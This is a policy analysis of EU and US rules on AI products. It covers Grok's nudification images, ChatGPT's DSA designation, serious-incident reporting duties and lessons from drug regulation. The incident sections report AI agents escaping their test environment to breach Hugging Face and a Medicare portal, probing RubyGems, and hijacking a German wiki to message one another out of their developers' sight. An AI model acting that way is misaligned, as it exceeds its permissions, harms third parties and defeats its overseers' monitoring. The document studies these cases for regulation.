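The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who intends to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of this term excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so someone at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo would be dealt with under criminal law instead. In June, negotiators also agreed on separate EU rules under which people who design AI systems that create child sexual abuse images could go to prison, according to The News' *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026).

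Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when authorities have not vigorously enforced the old ones. This is a strong point for Grok on X, because X already had a duty to assess the function in advance. The new law also relies on that duty. Where an AI system forms part of a very large platform, the "first point of entry" is the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X's assessments left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act, but authorities have little to start from when a platform's assessments omit a function.

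The objection is weaker for small websites that only digitally undress people. They are far too small for the Digital Services Act to require a risk assessment from them, and until this year no single EU law specifically prohibited their product. The ban gives authorities a simple charge to bring against them, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover and the power to remove products from the market, according to Euronews (2026).

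Using that power will be harder. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU within a day or so of the ban taking effect, though that is too soon to call the ban a failure. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported a more worrying complaint from 81 members of the European Parliament, who said that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. The Commission is responsible for Grok, but national authorities are responsible for most of the small sites.

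### The five facts

| Fact | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|
| Checks before release | None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The Commission is investigating whether X made the separate assessment due before a major new function. |
| Harm | Users made an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them of real people who had not consented. About 23,000 appeared to show children. |
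| Who noticed first | The people in the pictures, other users and journalists. The misuse was well known from earlier tools. |
| Time to notice and remedy | X introduced its first restriction 7 days after Reuters' report and a broader one after 12. Reporters could still get such images from Grok later in January. |
| Cost and what remained | X lost little by restricting the function. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X, and nobody can recall the copies. Both main investigations remain open. |

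## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act: yearly risk assessment and outside audit

When Grok's images appeared, X had been legally required for more than two years to assess the risks of its service. OpenAI had no such duty for ChatGPT until 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated the chatbot a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. Before then, only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had that status, and no AI chatbot had been subject to the Act's strictest rules.

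Those rules concern what the Act calls systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public health. The company still assesses itself, but it has to repeat the assessment at least once a year, on a product that people are already using. Auditors, regulators and researchers can check parts of its work. In 2023, Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted to apply this approach to large AI models.

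### Why the designation took almost four years

The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission relied on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million for ChatGPT search and publishes such figures without endorsing how they are calculated, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The earliest counts in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest come from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

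| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | about 120 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, which ChatGPT could not do when it launched in 2022. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they proposed treating ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, when OpenAI was about to add web access. After adding web access, OpenAI counted only the people who used the search features. In April 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users worldwide, but its latest count of EU search users was 3.7 million short of the threshold.

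OpenAI publishes a new user count every six months. If the average grew at a steady rate between March and September 2025, it passed the 45 million threshold in April, the month of the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI did not publish a figure above that threshold until October.

The Commission then took ten more months. It had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*), but it was still working on the question in late April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). ChatGPT's user count was far above the threshold, so the harder problem was probably its legal category. Lawmakers wrote the Act for services that spread other people's content, but ChatGPT also writes its own. The German media law scholar Mast nonetheless considers the decision defensible,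 because many people use ChatGPT to search and the Act lets a search engine present its results in any format (2026, *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*).

The Commission could have acted sooner, because the Act lets it use any information it has about a service's size if it gives the company ten working days to respond. But a faster decision would have saved only months. A duty that depends on the number of users always begins after a product has spread, so it cannot replace a check before release.

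### When the duties begin

Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, both wrote that OpenAI had until the end of November 2026, which is only three months after the designation. The European Commission's notice, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives the deadline as "by January 2027". Under Article 33 of the Act, the duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company, so they begin on 31 December 2026 if the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement.

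The Commission applied the same rule to the first companies it designated. It notified them on 25 April 2023, and their duties took effect on 25 August, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the date its duties begin. Mast notes that missing this deadline would not trigger an automatic penalty.

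### The four duties

Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, covers risks that come from the design of the service, from the way it works or from the way people use it. The company must judge how severe and how probable they are. It must consider at least four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
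- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, harm to public health and to minors, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being".

Because the article covers risks from use, OpenAI cannot leave out a danger by arguing, as it did in the Raine case, that its terms forbid the behaviour. It must also examine how its advertising affects these risks. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026 and at first chose them partly by conversation topic, so it should consider what it shows to someone writing about despair.

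OpenAI will also have to carry out an extra assessment before releasing a new function likely to have a "critical impact", the requirement at issue in the Grok case. This adds a check before release to a law that otherwise deals with products already in use. It is unclear when a new model or update would count as such a function. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and probably would not have called its impact critical. But if only the yearly assessment applies, much of that assessment may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

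Under Article 35, the company must use "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it finds. The Act's examples include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting its algorithms, and checking users' ages. The Act sets no numerical target, so a company can comply without showing that harm fell by a particular amount.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor gets access to data and premises and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year. It also cannot audit the company for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends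 on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

The auditor judges whether the company complied with the Act. For OpenAI, that could mean checking how it counts users in distress and whether it tested its safeguards in long conversations. An auditor who only confirms that OpenAI wrote a report on time and covered the listed risks would add little.

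Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to the company's data. Regulators can demand any data they need to check compliance. Researchers can apply to the authority of the country where the company is established, which for OpenAI is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. If the authority approves, it asks the company for the data. If the company does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, the company has 15 days to propose an alternative, and the authority decides whether to accept it.

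A separate rule gives a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to the service's public data. This is much more useful on a social network, where many posts are public, than on ChatGPT, where conversations are private, so outside research on ChatGPT will depend mainly on the approved requests. Researchers may not need to read anyone's conversations. They could ask, for instance, how often users showed signs of distress under each version of the model, and whether the same people came back in distress a month later.

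### Whether the duties reach ordinary chat

People use ChatGPT for much more than searching the web, and the Commission's announcement does not make clear whether the duties cover those other uses. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering information retrieval but not conversation. The user count fits this reading because it includes only search. The Commission's earlier designations fit it too, since they covered Snapchat for its social network but not its messages, and WhatsApp for its Channels, which broadcast to the public.

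Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would extend the assessment to the rest of the product. The Commission's notice is compatible with this reading. In it, the Commission calls ChatGPT as a whole a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and claims powers to investigate "where applicable, any related system".

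Chat and search are harder to separate in ChatGPT than private messages and Channels are in WhatsApp, which weakens the comparison. A private WhatsApp message does not affect what appears in a Channel, whereas the same chatbot writes both chat and search answers in ChatGPT, and one conversation can move between them. However, if sharing technology were enough to make two functions related, a company's whole product range might come under the Act as soon as one part passed the threshold, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

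In a middle reading, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if chat is not a related system, Article 34 lets regulators examine how the model's design affects the information people receive. The table shows how the three readings apply to someone who confides in ChatGPT for months.

| Reading | What OpenAI has to assess | What this means for the user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Answers that draw on the web | OpenAI must consider the moment when the user asks it to find a crisis line, but not the months of conversation before it |
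| Search and the model behind it | Also how the model selects, words and ranks information in those answers | OpenAI must consider the model's tendency to agree with users where it affects search answers |
| Chat as a related system | Conversations with and without a web search | OpenAI must also consider attachment, delusions and the failure of safeguards in long conversations |

This dispute matters more for the risk to mental well-being than for most of the other risks. False claims about an election often appear in answers that use the web, so even the narrowest reading covers many of them. But a person who grows dependent on ChatGPT may never ask it to search for anything. The narrowest reading would therefore let OpenAI leave out of its risk assessment many of the users who, by its own estimate, show signs of suicidal planning.

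The broad reading is also better because it would cover harm that builds up over months of use. Mast suggests that the AI Act could deal with risks at the level of the model, while the Digital Services Act deals with risks from the service in actual use. Slow harm is a risk of the second kind, and the AI Act largely doesn't cover it. If the Digital Services Act covers only ChatGPT's web search, neither law clearly requires OpenAI to assess this harm to its users.

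OpenAI will have to choose a reading before the Commission or a court settles the matter, and the lawsuits over ChatGPT give it a reason to choose a narrow one. Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they pass the threshold. Until then, OpenAI is the only maker of a stand-alone chatbot that has to write such a report.

### How the duties have worked since 2023

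The first 19 services, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, have had these duties since August 2023. The public could not read their first assessments until late November 2024, and the delay, redactions and differing formats immediately raised questions (Albert, 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*). According to the copy of the Act on legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, a company can wait up to three months after receiving the auditor's report before publishing. It can also remove confidential passages from the public version, but not from the one it sends to regulators.

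Repeating the risk assessments has not clearly improved them. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the assessments published in November 2025 with the first set. It finds no substantive change in how the companies understood and handled risks to elections and public debate. The comparison covers only that group of risks, and both organisations campaign on democracy and rights, so they may expect more than the law requires.

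The Commission has reached a similar view of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it accused the company of failing to properly assess the risk of fraudulent advertisements, which had appeared billions of times to users in the EU. Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged across its first four yearly reports. Meta can still reply, and the Commission may change its mind. If the finding stands, it will show that a company can report the same risk every year without dealing with it.

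Meta also has to undergo an audit every year, but the faults that the Commission now alleges persisted, whatever its auditors recommended. The auditors may have missed the problem, or the company may have rejected their advice or followed it badly. Auditors cannot force a company to change, so their work depends on regulators reading the reports and acting on them.

Regulators have given the companies little guidance on what a good assessment looks like. The Act requires a board of national authorities to report each year on the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a critical study of the board's first report, found that it mostly compiled descriptions. In its second report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) again described what companies do without recommending any practices. It did mention concerns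 about chatbots and the mental well-being of minors, so OpenAI cannot treat that risk as little known.

#### Researchers and data

Early experience with data access was discouraging. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) worked with outside researchers and found that their obstacles were often practical. The researchers could suggest possible systemic risks even though the law defined the term vaguely. PPC Land reports that researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications Germany's national authority received by the end of 2025. Eight applications in one country are too few to judge the system, and researchers can withdraw for many reasons, but the low number shows that they had made little use of it.

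In a more promising example, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, is using approved access to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same route to study ChatGPT. Health data would be harder to obtain than data on clicks, because the most useful records are also the most private. OpenAI could reduce that problem by preparing anonymous totals in advance, but the Act does not require this before somebody asks.

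#### Fines

By the end of August 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act, totalling 870 million euros: 120 million on X, 200 million on the online marketplace Temu and 550 million on AliExpress. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. Temu's case is the most relevant to OpenAI because the Commission fined it for a poor risk assessment. The fine came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation.

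None of the three fines concerned mental well-being. The Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, almost three years after the platforms' duties began. In November it told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). These cases are slow partly because harm to mental well-being is as hard to prove for social media as for ChatGPT.

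### What this record suggests for ChatGPT

The table shows when ChatGPT would reach similar steps if they took as long as they did for earlier services. Each estimate is based on one precedent, and the Commission may work faster now that it has more experience.

| Step | Time in the earlier case | Same pace for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The public can read the first assessment | 15 months after the first companies' duties began | Around the end of March 2028 |
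| The Commission fines a company for a poor assessment | 24 months after Temu's designation | Around the end of August 2028 |
| The Commission issues a preliminary finding on addictive design | Almost 35 months after Instagram's duties began | November 2029 |

On this timetable, the public would first read OpenAI's assessment more than five years after ChatGPT's launch. The report would describe the product as it was at the end of 2026. The prospect of fines could still influence OpenAI before the Commission imposes any.

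The Commission can get information well before the first audit. Once its risk assessment is complete, OpenAI must send it to the Commission without undue delay, and must provide the supporting documents on request. In January the Commission could ask which conversations the assessment covered, how many users showed signs of distress under each recent model, and what OpenAI changed as a result. If OpenAI has left out ordinary chat, the Commission could challenge that choice at once.

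## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: harm before any release

Most duties in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act apply to products that people can already use. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and compromised some of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models had never been released. The harm came from the kind of testing that is supposed to find dangers before release, and it affected a company that had no part in the test.

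The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face caught and contained it, told law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after this disclosure. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were behind the breach.

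### The duty to report a serious incident

One of the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act is to record and report serious incidents. The developer must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. The Act sets no number of days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the deadline as "without undue delay".

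A serious incident, in the definition that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

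The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. It also defines the incident by what an AI *system* did, although Article 55 regulates *models*.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 16 July or later, its five-day deadline fell no earlier than 21 July, the day of its public announcement.

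The Code also tries to make companies less afraid of reporting. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code's signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Without that assurance, a company with an ambiguous case would have a strong reason to argue that the case fell below the threshold.

### Whether OpenAI owed a report

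OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They differ on both the status of the models and the seriousness of the harm.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models used in research and development before release. OpenAI's technical report supports this argument, stating that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

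The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's text supports them on the status of the models. Its exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it does not fit a test of a model already on sale. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the research model, and DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. Article 55 does not require the incident to involve a customer or happen through the commercial product.

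For the research model alone, Küsters has the stronger case, though several passages in the Act point the other way:

- Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, whereas OpenAI had planned a closed test.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and a recital on this duty mentions serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". These words may mean only that a provider answers for the development of a model it later releases.
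- Another recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build the next version of ChatGPT might not meet that condition.

Andrš argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and the last of these passages gives her some support. That passage is a recital, though, so it can only help interpret the articles and cannot create a duty they exclude.

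The breach also may not have caused the kind of harm that makes an incident serious under the Act. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the breach meets the definition. It might count as a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights if it exposed personal data, but when OpenAI disclosed it, it was still unclear whether anyone's data had been taken, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. It might also count as serious harm to property if computer systems are property and securing them again costs enough. The Act settles neither point. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

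Bastians and Herbosch's reading is slightly better. If OpenAI had tested the research model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same harm, but the argument for a duty to report would have rested mainly on recitals. The duty is therefore weakest for the models that most need outside attention, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased and may run with fewer safeguards than its products.

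### Other incidents that came to light

Several incidents from earlier in 2026 became public only after the Hugging Face breach. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told the news service Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

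If OpenAI's description is right, the company probably did not have to file a report, because harmless use of a public registry leads to none of the four results. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt might fall below the reporting threshold. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported two days later that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident.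 Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks by a Commission spokesman, who said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The Commission does not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

The Australian case raises a different problem, slow detection and disclosure. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. The government learned of it only in September. Based on these dates, OpenAI took between one and three months to notice the breach. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable",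 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI's monitoring eventually worked, since the company found the breach itself. But even if the breach had met the definition, Article 55 would have been little help to the Australian government, because it requires a report to the AI Office and European authorities, not to the victim.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | What OpenAI reported to an authority |
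|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers published it in September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers discovered it | Accounts conflict |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI discovered it and later told the government | An email to the Australian government in September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face detected and disclosed it | A report to the AI Office |

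Other companies had such incidents too. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

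### What the AI Office asked

The duty to report already applied in July, but the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until three weeks after the breach. Press reports have sometimes conflated its later requests for information, so the table lists them separately.

| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | More than 30 AI companies | Compliance with the rules for general-purpose models, with extra questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk |
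| Reported on 14 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | How they contain and test their models, after the summer's breaches |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices |

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, notes that the August requests came after the hacking incidents. Most of the recipients had no connection with the Hugging Face breach, so the requests were not an investigation of that breach alone. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them as the end of a grace period in which providers could prepare. He represents providers and had found the earlier supervision very cooperative.

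In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were new requests or the extra questions from August. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told the AI Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the two companies. One topic of the requests was whether those models run in environments they cannot escape.

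The November questions were a further step. According to Uuk, they also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By asking how many incidents had occurred, the Commission avoided part of the dispute over definitions. A company may decide that an event is not serious enough to report, but it must still answer a direct question about it or risk a fine.

This method depends on people who can check the answers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received the August request. The European Commission also calls technical discussions with companies its first tool of choice. Discussions suit a field where nobody has settled what good containment looks like, but they gave the AI Office no publicly known warning in July.

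### The American state laws

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require reports of "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Disputed |
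| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered; large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | Covered by the same definition |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | Covered by the same definition; the law also requires yearly outside audits |

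These laws handle unreleased models better than the AI Act does. California's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the state expected such cases. The obstacle to mandatory reporting is the harm requirement. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage.

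The fourth kind needs no injury, but it has several conditions. A model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against each condition:

- Deception was arguable, because the models got round restrictions, but nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide it.
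- The evaluation was probably not designed to elicit the behaviour, since OpenAI did not expect its models to attack a real company.
- Higher catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, because the breach did limited damage and was far removed from mass injury.

California officials later said that the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference. OpenAI said nothing about Medicare for a month, which is twice California's limit and ten times New York's, but none of these deadlines starts until an event meets the definition.

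The White House has asked for more than the states require. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had itself told the government, and the department processed none of the applications. A federal official is now designing a process for such reports. Federal agencies' published practices for handling incidents are voluntary.

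### What reports can show when the company decides what counts

Under all these laws, the developer first has to notice an incident and then decide whether it meets the definition, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of incidents. If one company has 20 incidents, notices ten and reports all ten, and another has 40, notices ten and reports five, the first company is more careful and has half as many incidents but files twice as many reports. A regulator that ranked companies by their reports would wrongly conclude that the first company was the worse of the two.

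Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem in the state laws. A company has to report an event only if it involved deception or raised catastrophic risk, but it often cannot know whether that happened until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on how much the government or the public is likely to learn about risk from an event. Companies would then have to report events that were unexpected or revealed a security failure, even if nobody was hurt.

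The Code of Practice already contains part of a solution. Hennis notes that companies must consider "near misses" when identifying risks and deciding whether to reassess them, although they need to report only serious incidents. The Code also suggests watching public forums for patterns of use. Doing so might have revealed the agents on the German wiki. GovAI's brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules about which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

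More reports would mean more work for regulators, and 36 people could easily miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. Companies also need their engineers to stop an attack before writing about it. Arnold and Llerena would reduce both problems by allowing a short first notice with details later, and by collecting less urgent events in periodic reports. This seems right for a case like Medicare, because OpenAI did not need to understand the breach completely before telling the Australian government about it.

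Voluntary disclosure has produced a good deal of information. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed an outside investigation, and in September it announced an internal framework for disclosing incidents faster. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). But a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, and it can stop disclosing at any time. The voluntary investigations also had a limited scope and left important questions open, according to GovAI's brief.

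Authorities can test a company's reporting by checking whether it had already recorded incidents that other people found, and when. Hugging Face and outside researchers revealed three of OpenAI's incidents before OpenAI had told the public about any of them. Three cases are too few to estimate how many others remain unknown, and outsiders are more likely to find incidents that leave public traces. Still, this comparison tests the company's records instead of relying on them. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, which should give it more cases to compare.

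### The five facts

| Fact | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Checks before release | OpenAI was still evaluating the models internally. One was a research model it had not released, and another was already on the market. |
| Harm | OpenAI's models compromised part of another company's systems. Nobody was injured. |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face detected the breach. OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. |
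| Time to notice and remedy | Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. The AI Office was still asking questions in November. |
| Cost and what remained | OpenAI halted development and testing of advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Whether the AI Act covers models that a company never releases remains unsettled. |

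## Medicines, medical devices and aircraft: the record of older rules

AI developers decide which incidents to report, so nobody knows how many they leave out. Doctors also decide whether to report the side effects of medicines, but researchers have measured how many go unreported and how often problems emerge after a regulator approves a product. Similar records exist for medical devices and aircraft, where the rules leave more of the checking to the maker.

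### What medicine trials miss

A company usually tests a new medicine on people in three phases. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 it tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 it compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The company runs the trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

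The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that most of the trials behind a drug's approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Such trials miss rare and slow harms for the same reasons that chatbot tests do. A side effect that strikes 1 patient in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 patients, but it would affect about 100 of a million later users.

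In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the strongest kind on a US label) and safety notices from the FDA. During a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines (32%) had at least one such event. For those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

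Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals; 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety notices, after which doctors could still prescribe the drug with more care. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, took the notices as a sign that the FDA's monitoring works. The count doesn't measure how much the trials caught, because it leaves out every drug that failed its trials or that the FDA rejected.

Downing and colleagues also looked for features, known at the time of approval, that went with later trouble.

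| Feature of the medicine or its approval | Rate of later safety events, compared with medicines without the feature |
|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric illness | 3.78 times |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 times |
| Biologic (made from living cells or organisms) | 1.93 times |
| Approval close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 times |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 times |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and confirm the benefit later. The FDA therefore knows less when it decides, which may explain the higher rate. But the quickest reviews had the fewest problems. Reviewers probably finish early when the evidence is clear, and come close to the deadline when it is unclear or they are short of time. These associations can't separate the two explanations, but they suggest that the length of a check is a poor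 measure of its quality, and that a decision made against a deadline deserves more suspicion than one that was simply quick. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week with the launch party already planned, which looks more like a decision made against a deadline.

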